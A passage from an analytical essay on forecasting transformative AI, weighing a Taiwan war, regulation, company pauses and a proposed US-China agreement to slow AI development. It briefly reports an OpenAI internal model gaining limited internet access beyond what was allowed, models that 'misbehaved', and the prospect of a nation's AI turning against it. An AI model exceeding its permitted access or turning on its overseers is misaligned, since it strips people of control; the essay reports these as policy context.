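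A shortage of data could also limit progress. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for correct answers. They can generate almost unlimited practice when a computer can check the answer. A model that has to learn how to run a factory or negotiate a contract has far fewer chances to practise. The AI Futures Model has no separate input for data and assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of its authors, set his own median about a year and a half later than the model's, partly for this reason. Kokotajlo thinks that learning from large numbers of AI systems already at work might make up for the shortage, but he isn't sure.

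All these models also become less reliable over longer horizons. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has, and say they "wouldn't dream" of confidently extending this one for thirty years. METR's trend began in 2019, so by that rule it supports forecasts up to about 2033, roughly the first third of a twenty-year window starting now. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it, but the models provide little evidence about how likely either of those is. In August 2026, Lifland left a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070, even assuming that AI development went as fast as technically feasible.

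## Estimating the chance and the effect of war

The models in the previous section assume that Taiwan's chip factories keep running. To account for war, a forecaster needs to estimate the chance that a war starts before transformative AI arrives, and how long that war would delay it.

The word "before" makes a noticeable difference. Suppose war has a 3% chance of starting each year and transformative AI has a 4.5% chance of arriving, which is the yearly rate behind a 60% forecast over twenty years. The chance of a war at some point in the twenty years is about 46%, but in many of those cases the AI arrives first. The chance that war comes first is

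0.03/(0.03 + 0.045) × (1 − 0.54 × 0.40) ≈ 0.31

Here 0.54 is the chance of twenty years without war and 0.40 is the chance of twenty years without transformative AI, so the bracket gives the chance that war, transformative AI or both happen in that time. The fraction is the share of those cases in which war comes first. So there is only about a 31% chance of a war that could delay the AI.

### How often great powers fight

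Two wars in the 126 years since 1900 have drawn in most of the great powers. That is a rate of 1.6% a year, which implies about a 27% chance of another such war within twenty years. Counting the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other from 1950 to 1953, raises the chance to 38%. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons make earlier wars a poor guide might start in 1945 instead. Applying Laplace's rule to the 81 years since then without another world war gives 20/102, or about 20%.

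The forecasts that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected for their 2023 essay cover a similar range. Metaculus members put the chance of a great-power war by 2043 at 45% and the chance of a third world war by 2050 at 23%. A group of about thirty superforecasters and subject experts gave a 2% chance to a nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Such a war is much more extreme than the events in the Metaculus forecasts, and a far smaller war could still stop chip production.

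These figures are only a starting point, because a great-power war and a loss of AI chips could each happen without the other. A war between Russia and NATO might not affect Taiwan's chip factories, and a Chinese blockade could stop their exports before any fighting began.

### Forecasts for Taiwan

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders rely heavily on polls of international-relations scholars, who had predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine by three to one. In three yearly polls, 6%, 11% and 7% of respondents predicted that China would use force against Taiwan within a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated the average, about 8%, as a rough yearly probability of such an attack, which gives a 34% chance over five years and 71% over fifteen.

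The 71% deserves little weight because it is the share of scholars who expect a war, not the probability of one. If every scholar thought the chance of war was 8%, none of them would predict a war, and the poll would show 0%.

In July 2021, the median estimate from six superforecasters was a 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. They also gave a 75% chance that the United States would try to sink Chinese ships if China invaded. The five years ended in July 2026 without such a conflict. The forecasters had considered that the most likely outcome, so it is only weak evidence about whether 14% was right.

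More recent estimates come from open forecasting sites and markets. Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) gave a 20% chance of an invasion before 2028 in a copy from 2025. By October that year the same question, written by the member casens (2022), stood at 12%. In November 2025, 90 forecasters on a question linked from that page put the chance of a full-scale blockade at 40% before 2030 and 70% before 2035. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives a much lower estimate, a 1% chance of any invasion, blockade or attack on the main island within six months.

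The table converts these forecasts to yearly rates. It also includes a price from the betting market Polymarket, which Miller (2026) reports in *U.S. Military Engagement*.

| Forecast | Event | Chance | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six superforecasters, July 2021 | Conflict with at least 100 deaths within five years | 14% | 3% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Full-scale invasion before 2028 | 12% | 6% |
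| Metaculus, November 2025 | Full-scale blockade before 2030 | 40% | 12% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, December 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack within six months | 1% | 2% |
| Polymarket, April 2026 | Invasion by 30 June 2026 | 2.5% | 13% |

The Polymarket rate is almost certainly too high. At a price of 2.5%, a trader who thinks an invasion is impossible has to stake $39 to win $1, so few people bother to correct the price. Annualising then turns a small error over two months into a large one. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quoted similarly high figures from Manifold, where people bet play money: 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The essay called the 22% a bit high, and its author had bet against it.

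Most specialists who commented in 2026 expected no invasion of Taiwan soon. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* quotes the Economist Intelligence Unit, which in May called a deliberate invasion unlikely, mainly because the United States might intervene. It also quotes the analyst Amanda Hsiao, who said in March that China's purge of its top generals had put off the option of invading for at least two years. According to *Will China invade Taiwan before 2027?*, a copy of a Polymarket page, American intelligence agencies reached a similar view in March.

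A chance of 2% to 3% a year seems a reasonable estimate for a war or blockade that stops most of Taiwan's chip exports for months, which gives about 33% to 46% over twenty years. This is consistent with the forecasts of the superforecasters and the RAND crowd, and with the history of great-power war. The Metaculus blockade forecast implies a higher chance, but that question had only 90 forecasters, and a "full-scale blockade" might last a few weeks.

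### Converting between periods

Forecasts of war usually cover a few years, so anyone who needs a twenty-year figure has to extend them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this with the superforecasters' 14%. If the yearly rate is constant, each five-year period has an 86% chance of passing without a conflict:

- over ten years, 1 − 0.86² ≈ 26%
- over fifteen years, 1 − 0.86³ ≈ 36%
- over twenty years, 1 − 0.86⁴ ≈ 45%.

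The conversion assumes a constant annual risk, so it is wrong if some years are more dangerous than others. In the 2025 copy of the Metaculus question on an invasion of Taiwan, forecasters put the chance at 5% before 2026, 20% before 2028, 30% before 2030 and 41% before 2035. Those answers imply a risk of about 8% a year in 2026 and 2027, 6% or 7% in the next two years, and 3% a year in the early 2030s. The forecasters were probably thinking of 2027 because Xi Jinping has told China's army to be able to take Taiwan by then. If they were right, a constant rate taken from the years around 2027 would greatly overstate the risk in the 2030s.

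The purges could instead delay the risk. Hõbepappel (2026), in *Where There Is No Will*, notes that the commission in charge of China's armed forces has shrunk to two men with other demanding jobs, and thinks it is unlikely to launch an attack in that state. He also considers a more worrying explanation, that Xi removed his top general for thinking an immediate attack infeasible and preferring a target date of 2035.

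Longer-term trends also point to a rising rate. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025) describes a rapid increase in Beijing's pressure on the island over the past five years. Bloomberg Economics (2026) doesn't think war is imminent, but expects the risk to keep growing as China's forces improve. For instance, China is on track to have more submarines than the United States sometime between 2030 and 2035.

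AI itself could raise the rate. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* argues that if only the United States were about to get AI that gave it an unbeatable military advantage, China's best move would be to destroy the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. China could do so with missiles, without invading. Lawfare makes a similar argument about Chinese leaders who come to believe that an American breakthrough is near.

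Some support for this comes from a strategy game in which players act out an AI race between countries and companies. In about a third of the most recent games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), compute was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and China's military seized TSMC's factories. But the players knew the game was about AI, and real leaders may care much more about other things.

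Assuming a constant rate also overstates the long-run chance of war when forecasters are unsure what the rate is. Suppose there is an even chance that China has no intention of attacking and an even chance that it has a 28% chance of attacking in each five-year period. The chance of an attack in the first five years is still 14%. But the longer peace lasts, the more likely it is that China never intended to attack, so the chance is 31% over fifteen years and 37% over twenty, compared with 36% and 45% at a constant 14% per five years.

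### The estimate of 40% and 75%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combined these forecasts into one probability, which they used to estimate the chance of transformative AGI by 2043. They started with figures towards the lower end of the forecasts, about 30% for an attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They then raised the estimate because they expected progress towards AGI to make war more likely, and settled on a 40% chance of severe war by 2042.

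Given such a war, they thought it 75% likely to push AGI past the deadline. The fighting might be limited, or start so late that AGI was almost finished. The chance that war causes the forecast to fail is therefore

0.40 × 0.75 = **0.30**

and the chance of avoiding this is 70%, which became one of the ten factors behind their overall 0.4%.

The 40% estimate is reasonable. It is slightly below the 45% that the superforecasters' rate gives over twenty years, although their question also counted much smaller conflicts. More than three years have since passed without such a war, so if the risk is the same every year, the chance for the remaining sixteen years, 2027 to 2042, is about 34%, and the product would be about 26%. However, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the risk to rise as AI advanced, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so they might not accept the reduction.

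The 75% is harder to defend now because most forecasts of AGI's arrival have moved earlier since 2023. They assumed that AGI would most probably arrive near the end of the period, if at all, and told readers who expected it within five or ten years to lower their estimate of the risk of derailment substantially. A five-year delay would move an arrival date of 2040 to 2045, past their deadline, but would move 2032 only to 2037. A war that started in the same year and lasted as long would therefore be less likely to delay AGI past the deadline.

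### From Taiwan's factories to a training run

Figures for Taiwan's share of advanced chips differ widely. The Bloomberg report puts the island's share of the most advanced logic chips, including those for phones and computers, at 62%, based on factory capacity in 2024. The Council on Foreign Relations says TSMC makes around 90% of leading-edge chips for AI and quantum computing, including those it makes outside Taiwan.

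TSMC still makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that one of the six factories TSMC plans in Arizona is running, and that the site will take time to supply a substantial share of demand. Taiwan's share of AI chips in 2026 is therefore probably much closer to 90% than to 62%.

A war can stop TSMC's factories without anyone bombing them. Its former chairman Mark Liu said that "nobody can control TSMC by force", since the factories need constant supplies of chemicals, spare parts and software from abroad. Yadav and Reason studied how Taiwan might keep China from taking over the factories. They thought threatening to blow them up would not deter China, and quiet sabotage was more credible. For example, engineers could ruin the patterned plates used to project a chip's design onto silicon, and might do so even if their government told them not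 to.

In Bloomberg's blockade scenario, chip buyers' inventories run out within weeks and the output of advanced electronics falls by 60%. In its scenario of a war between China and the United States, that output falls by 75% outside China, because export bans and closed shipping lanes also disrupt factories elsewhere.

If a war destroyed every factory in Taiwan, AI developers would be better off than phone makers, because they would still have the chips in their data centres. Training runs in progress could continue, but compute would stop growing. Kwa's model, described in the previous section, has compute growing 2.6-fold a year, so after twenty months without new chips developers would have about a fifth of the compute they had expected. Some of that might also go to the military.

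A reasonable rough rule is that AI is delayed by about as long as developers go without new chips. In the example from Kwa's model, which counts the experiments that developers can't run, halving compute's yearly growth factor for two years delayed the automation of AI research by two years. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, which reworks the AI 2027 scenario for a world with an invasion, quotes that scenario's estimate that better algorithms have produced about half of past progress. That estimate alone would suggest that progress would continue at about half speed, but it doesn't account for the lost experiments.

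Developers could buy less advanced chips from other manufacturers. Yadav and Reason estimate that training on older chips would multiply the cost by at most 10 to 20. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a tenfold cut in compute equals about two and a half years of growth, and a twentyfold cut about three. Electricity may be a tighter limit than money, since weaker chips would need far more of it, according to Andrew Erickson (2024).

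Money could run short as well. Bloomberg estimates that a war would reduce American output by 6.6% and world output by 9.6% in the first year. According to SemiWiki, a confidential 2022 report for the American chip industry estimated that losing Taiwan's chips alone would reduce American output by 11%. Investors might then stop paying for new data centres just as chips became scarce and expensive.

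A forecast of when transformative AI first arrives anywhere also has to consider China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion would hurt the West's AI development much more than China's, and could give China a decisive lead. The Taiwan essay treats this as less certain, because China also buys chips from Taiwan and the United States would almost certainly stop selling it chips. The United States would also still have the Arizona factory and whatever the American chipmaker Intel could produce. If China's own factories survived and improved quickly, they would limit how long a war could delay AI worldwide.

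### How long recovery would take

Estimates of recovery time run from months to decades, mostly because they measure different things. Bloomberg expects exports to restart within months if a blockade ends with the factories undamaged. It also expects that economic damage and the risk of escalation would end a blockade in well under a year.

If the factories were gone, the estimates would be much longer. The Taiwan essay cites one report's estimate that other firms would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a 2022 discussion's estimate that global production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The first figure is the time a competitor would need to make chips as good as TSMC's, while the second is the time the world would need to make as many chips as before, which requires building factories and their tools and training engineers to run them.

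Twenty months is too short for AI developers, who need huge numbers of chips as well as good ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that other manufacturers would have no spare capacity, and that adapting a chip design to a different factory takes time. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors* calls it nearly impossible to replace Taiwan's output even over several years. Tom's Hardware reports an expert's warning that one well-placed missile could leave the world without new iPhones for three years. It also reports an estimate that the United States will need at least 20 years to become independent of Taiwanese and Chinese chips.

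The 15-year figure, however, looks too pessimistic for AI. A commenter on the Taiwan essay notes that it predates the Arizona factory, which now appears to be ahead of schedule. AI developers also don't need the whole industry to recover, because they could outbid phone and car makers for the first advanced chips from new factories. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI companies could outbid Apple. Those companies have far more money now, though they might lose that advantage if the war destroyed their share prices.

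A war that destroys chip factories could plausibly interrupt normal supplies of AI chips for three to six years. A blockade might interrupt them for a year or less. A forecaster who thought the two equally likely, and estimated delays of five years and one year, would use an average delay of three years.

### Attacks on data centres and the war with Iran

The Taiwan essay predicts secret state programmes, attacks on factories and data centres, and even assassinations if governments come to see AI as a military asset. Commenters on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* add cyberattacks and weapons that disable power grids, which could stop a data centre without damaging the building.

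If chip factories kept running, developers could recover from such attacks fairly quickly. If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate for compute in Kwa's model, an attack that destroyed half of it would set the stock back by only about nine months, because most of the chips would be less than a year old. The same attack during a war over Taiwan would cause a much longer delay because nobody could replace the chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also worried that losing thousands of leading AI researchers, who live mostly around San Francisco and London, could set progress back by years.

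The war between the United States and Iran in 2026 affects the estimate mainly by making a war over Taiwan slightly more likely. Miller reports that the fighting used up nearly 90% of some American stocks of air-defence and precision missiles, which the United States would need to defend Taiwan. Polymarket's price for an invasion by the end of June rose only from 2% to 2.5%, and no invasion followed. Taiwan also imports most of its energy, so a conflict that interrupted fuel shipments for long enough could slow its chip factories even if nobody attacked the island.

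### War as an accelerator

Governments at war spend freely and ignore obstacles that would delay a project in peacetime. The best-known American case is the Manhattan Project, which tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, about three years after the project began. The project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. The US Army also paid for ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, to calculate the paths of artillery shells. Engineers finished it just after the war ended, and it helped start the American computer industry.

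A wartime government could similarly pool the chips of competing AI companies in one project, approve power stations in weeks and pay for chip factories that are too risky for private investors. Several years of such effort might outweigh a short interruption in supply. A state programme that doubled the yearly chance of transformative AI for five years would make up for a complete five-year halt if both fell within the forecast period.

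But the comparison with the 1940s has serious weaknesses. American factories were out of the enemy's reach, and the Manhattan Project could get the uranium it needed. An AI project during a war over Taiwan would be short of advanced chips, its most important input, and extra money couldn't produce more of them until someone had built the factories. Money is also less scarce in AI than it was in nuclear physics in 1942. Large technology firms were expected to issue bonds for AI in 2026 alone worth many times the full cost of the Manhattan Project.

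War also takes resources away from research that doesn't help to win it. The American government halted the production of television sets in 1942 so that factories could make military equipment. In a war lasting a year or two, an AI programme would probably concentrate on drones, code-breaking and cyberattacks, and that work might do little to advance AI that can run a laboratory.

Fear of war could speed up AI more than war itself, because governments would spend more while Taiwan's factories kept running. The most likely of the five scenarios in the Bloomberg report is a rise in tension without a major crisis, which costs the world economy only 0.2% of output in its first year. Such tension could lead governments to pay for AI projects and for chip factories outside Taiwan. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that it could also slow investment on the island. The net effect would still probably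 be to speed up AI, so a forecaster who counts only the wars that happen will overestimate how much politics slows it.

### The effect on a twenty-year forecast

The table starts from a 60% chance that transformative AI arrives within twenty years without disruption, at a constant yearly rate. It shows how that forecast changes with the chance of war and the length of the delay, assuming at most one war, no progress during the delay, and no extra effort by governments.

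| Yearly chance of war | AI delayed by 20 months | Delayed by 5 years | Delayed by 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | 58% | 56% |
| 3% | 59% | 56% | 49% |
| 6% | 58% | 53% | 40% |

With a 3% yearly chance of war and a five-year delay, the forecast falls by only about four percentage points, even though such a war could be the worst economic disaster since the 1940s. The effect is small because there is a good chance that the war never happens or starts after transformative AI arrives, and even a five-year delay often leaves enough time before the deadline. War would lower the forecast a lot only if it were likely and recovery took most of the twenty years.

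War also has a larger effect if transformative AI would otherwise arrive late. Suppose the whole 60% falls in the last five years of the period. A five-year delay caused by a war at any time in the first fifteen years would then push the AI past the deadline. At 3% a year, the chance of such a war is about 37%, and the forecast falls to 38% or less. This is close to the 42% from applying Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 30% to the same forecast, so assuming a late arrival explains most of their pessimism about war. People who disagree about how much war matters may therefore disagree mostly about when AI would arrive in peacetime.

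## Estimating the chance and the effect of regulation and deliberate pauses

A war would slow AI as a side effect, but governments and companies can also slow it on purpose. Forecasters often put all such slowdowns under the single heading of "regulation", although a law that requires safety tests and a ban on training have very different effects. It helps to estimate four events separately:

- Ordinary regulation sets conditions on AI development, such as tests before release, and lets it continue.
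- In a company's own pause, one developer stops some or all of its work on new models.
- A national limit on frontier training restricts how fast every company in a country can improve its most advanced models.
- An international agreement applies such a limit in several countries, including at least the United States and China.

### A base rate from past restraint

Scientists, voters and governments have held back other technologies that alarmed them. The table shows four well-known cases.

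| Technology | What stopped | Duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Certain gene-splicing experiments | About 7 months, 1974–75 | Worldwide |
| Nuclear power | Permits for new American reactors | 34 years, 1978–2012 | United States |
| Human cloning | Attempts to produce a cloned baby | Almost 30 years so far | Worldwide, as far as anyone knows |
| Genetically modified crops | New approvals in the European Union | Between 5 and 6 years, 1998–2004 | European Union |

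The recombinant DNA moratorium began when leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. Researchers complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, recommended safety rules, and most of the work then resumed.

The American halt in nuclear power is harder to interpret. Rising costs and slower growth in demand for electricity had already led utilities to cancel orders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for the halt. After the accident, utilities still finished dozens of reactors that were under construction. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its reactors and shut the last one in 2023, while China kept building new ones.

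Europe's halt on new genetically modified crops had little effect elsewhere, and the area planted with them worldwide roughly tripled while it lasted. Restraint on cloning babies has been much more widespread, but very few people wanted cloned babies, and some countries still let scientists clone human embryos for medical research.

None of the four cases involved the whole world giving up something of great commercial or military value for more than a year. With zero such stops in four cases, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 in 6, or about 17%, that the next case will produce one. All four technologies had caused serious alarm, so the estimate applies only once a technology has done the same. It is very rough, because four famous cases are not a fair sample and a longer list would include technologies that alarmed people and met no restraint at all.

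A long stop would probably be harder to achieve for AI than for any of these technologies. The leading companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year from it, armies want it, and each country fears that a rival will continue. But AI would be easier to inspect in one respect, because training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres full of chips that only a few factories can make, whereas a biologist could splice genes in an ordinary laboratory.

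### Ordinary regulation

Some regulation of advanced AI within twenty years is close to certain. The European Union already has an AI law, and the LEAP panel gave even odds that by 2030 a government would restrict the release of a new model. Such laws can last for decades, but they don't necessarily delay the technology much. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed American framework under which a government body would have to test new models before release. The body could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

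OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. If a law imposed that cost on all of a developer's compute, and compute grew 2.6-fold a year as in Kwa's model, the developer's growth would be set back once, by about ten weeks. Licensing rules that kept AI out of medicine or law could cause much longer delays, but only in forecasts that require AI to be widely used.

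### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its frontier work twice within three months. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened security and monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer but continued with smaller ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, which covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. An internal model had gained limited internet access, and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company barred such access before restarting.

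During the second pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

The September pause lasted eleven days, which is about 0.15% of a twenty-year window. Even if every developer had stopped for those eleven days, a 60% forecast would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Short pauses like this one will probably happen again, but forecasters don't need to subtract anything for them, because models that extrapolate from 2026 data already include their effect.

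A company's pause is unlikely to last long while its competitors keep working. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies at a staff meeting in September. If the leading American companies all agreed, a pause might last for months, but they would then face the same competitive pressure from Chinese developers.

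### Which events of 2026 change the odds of a longer stop

American competition law could prevent AI companies from coordinating a pause. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) also reports that Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. A ruling against the companies would make a voluntary pause much less likely. Congress could still order one, and companies that wanted to slow down would have more reason to ask for a law.

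The international declarations of November barely change the odds of a long pause in AI development. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, committing to outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), it sets no common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His request is weak evidence because he can't compel countries to act, but forecasters can check in November 2027 whether the United States and China have agreed to binding limits. If they have, a long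 pause will be much more likely.

The American midterm elections matter most because they gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the newsletter Transformer, judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. However, candidates campaigned mainly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Laws on those subjects would be ordinary regulation, so the election raises the chance of AI legislation in general more than the chance of a limit on training.

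OpenAI's pauses are modest evidence that a longer stop is possible. They show that a leading company will accept delays after a security failure, and that it can stop and restart its largest projects. OpenAI has since said it will argue for international standards on when development "should slow or stop". But it resumed work within days or weeks each time, after tightening security. A longer stop would probably require a failure that developers could not fix so quickly.

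### The estimates of 30% and 10%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 30% chance that regulation would delay transformative AGI past 2043, assuming that everything technical had gone well. They asked readers to imagine computers that can think and talk and are rapidly getting cheaper. People would fear for their jobs, there might be mass unrest, and governments would see a threat to national security. They expected governments to act under that pressure.

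They gave another 10% to delay caused by AI itself. Their reasoning was that a superintelligent AI might exist but still cost too much to use widely. It might then warn people to slow down, to prevent a catastrophe that would harm both them and it. The chance of at least one of the two delays is

1 − 0.70 × 0.90 = **0.37**

so together they would lower a 60% forecast to about 38%.

The 30% estimate suits their milestone better than others. Their milestone requires AI to do most human work at scale, so a law that kept AI out of hospitals and law firms could be enough to delay it past the deadline. If a forecast only requires the AI to exist, public alarm about such systems may come too late to affect the outcome, because the systems that cause the alarm already meet the definition. Like their estimate for war, the 30% also depends on their expectation that AGI would arrive late in the period,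 if at all.

AI caused delays in 2026 when OpenAI stopped work because its models had misbehaved. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had expected such delays to happen because a model advised them. A forecaster who keeps their 10% should therefore have it cover accidents and misbehaviour too. These may also lead governments to regulate, so the 70% and 90% may not be independent and should be multiplied with care. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates are conditional, which allows for this in principle.

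### A national limit on training

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* responded with four ways in which the government could slow American companies:

1. It could order a temporary pause by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. They would keep earning money but couldn't train new frontier models.
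2. It could set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results and code the company must publish. That would leave 5% for making models more capable.
3. It could allow companies to use AI in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next.
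4. It could set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe per month, and have independent assessors decide whether each company stays below it.

The AI Futures Project recommends starting with the simplest measures and choosing either the second or the third, not both. It considers the risk limit the best of the four if the government carries it out well, but also the easiest to abuse, because it relies on assessors' judgement. The requirement to publish safety research is meant to discourage companies from disguising capabilities work as safety research. Regulators may be unable to tell the two apart, but a company has little reason to disguise its work this way if competitors can read the results.

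The group thinks that the government could impose a pause today with almost no preparation, although some of the other measures might need an act of Congress. A serious accident or a sudden loss of jobs might persuade it to. The LEAP forecast for restrictions on releases doesn't measure how likely a pause is, since a government can delay a release and let training continue. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 30% doesn't measure it either, because it includes laws that restrict the use of AI and leaves out any limit too short to push AGI past the deadline. Some kind of limit within twenty years could therefore be more than 30% likely and still have little effect on the forecast.

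How long an American limit could last depends mainly on China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and methods and would progress more slowly without new ones. If China then kept going, the United States would probably lift the limit to stay ahead. A purely American limit would therefore delay the first transformative AI by about a year.

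Critics object that this would waste a year and give China an advantage. The group replies that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so racing ahead might only give China the same models sooner. If companies used a slowdown to improve security, the United States could even have a larger lead later. This argument is reasonable if security improves during that year, but limiting training does not by itself make a company harder to spy on.

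### An agreement between the United States and China

An international agreement could last much longer, since no rival would be catching up. The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The group describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report that its authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening.

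As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains, neither country would have to trust the other. The agreement would work in three stages:

1. The few companies that make AI chips would sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would check the deliveries.
2. Investigators would trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres that use unusual amounts of electricity. The group estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
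3. Owners would move the chips to licensed data centres, where monitoring equipment would show each country what the other was running. This equipment would take one or two years to develop.

The countries would then advance AI capabilities at the same pace, under a shared limit that they raise together. China might agree because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Kokotajlo also argues that both governments have a reason to hold back that they didn't have with nuclear weapons, because a country's own AI could turn against it.

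Plan A warns that such an agreement could eventually collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Astral Codex Ten therefore suggests that the countries should plan to achieve their aims within a decade or two. By then someone might also have trained a dangerous AI on the hidden 1.5% of chips, or better algorithms might have made it possible to train one on a university's computers.

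A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* thinks the last of these could happen much sooner, because the plan lets researchers keep publishing their ideas. Another commenter replies that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute, so small groups are unlikely to find such a breakthrough. Kokotajlo is open to stricter controls if there is enough political support, but notes that limits on what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

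Other critics doubt that the politics would work. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan explains in detail how each country could monitor and punish the other, but not how they would make decisions together. This gap is serious because they would have to agree repeatedly on how far to raise the limit. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, accepts that inspectors could see large data centres and chip factories, but objects that the plan takes other countries' cooperation for granted.

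An agreement could also make a later race faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that companies would keep accumulating chips while the limit held, and could use all of them at once if it broke down. Kokotajlo thinks they might then have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as at the start of the agreement. Even a tenfold increase equals about two and a half years of normal growth, so a breakdown would undo part of the delay.

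Plan A proposes placing American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could disable or destroy the other's if the other cheated. Friedman argues that this could tempt a government to strike first in a crisis. If he is right, the agreement would also raise the chance of a war that delays AI by destroying chips.

### How much an agreement would delay transformative AI

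Plan A would delay superintelligence by ten years but transformative AI by much less. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. The two governments halt progress in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts and is already transformative by any definition used so far. Since superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, the plan delays transformative AI by perhaps two or three years, and the forecast for 2046 hardly changes.

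The timing may also be a problem. The interview with Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which a president decides to seek the agreement in 2028 or 2029. The undisrupted forecast by Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, has a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all office work before 2028. If they are right, an agreement that takes years to negotiate and verify would come too late to delay transformative AI.

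A stricter treaty could have a much larger effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes delaying superintelligence until people can build it safely, which its authors think could take decades. They don't expect governments to adopt the agreement soon and suggest working towards it in stages. If such a treaty stopped AI training well below the level of human experts, it could prevent transformative AI from arriving within twenty years.

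The table shows how different pauses would change a 60% forecast based on a constant yearly rate of arrival. It assumes that the pause starts immediately and halts all progress worldwide, and that work then resumes at its old pace.

| Chance of the stop | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 10 years | Lasts past the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 59% | 57% |
| 10% | 60% | 58% | 54% |
| 20% | 60% | 55% | 48% |
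| 30% | 59% | 53% | 42% |

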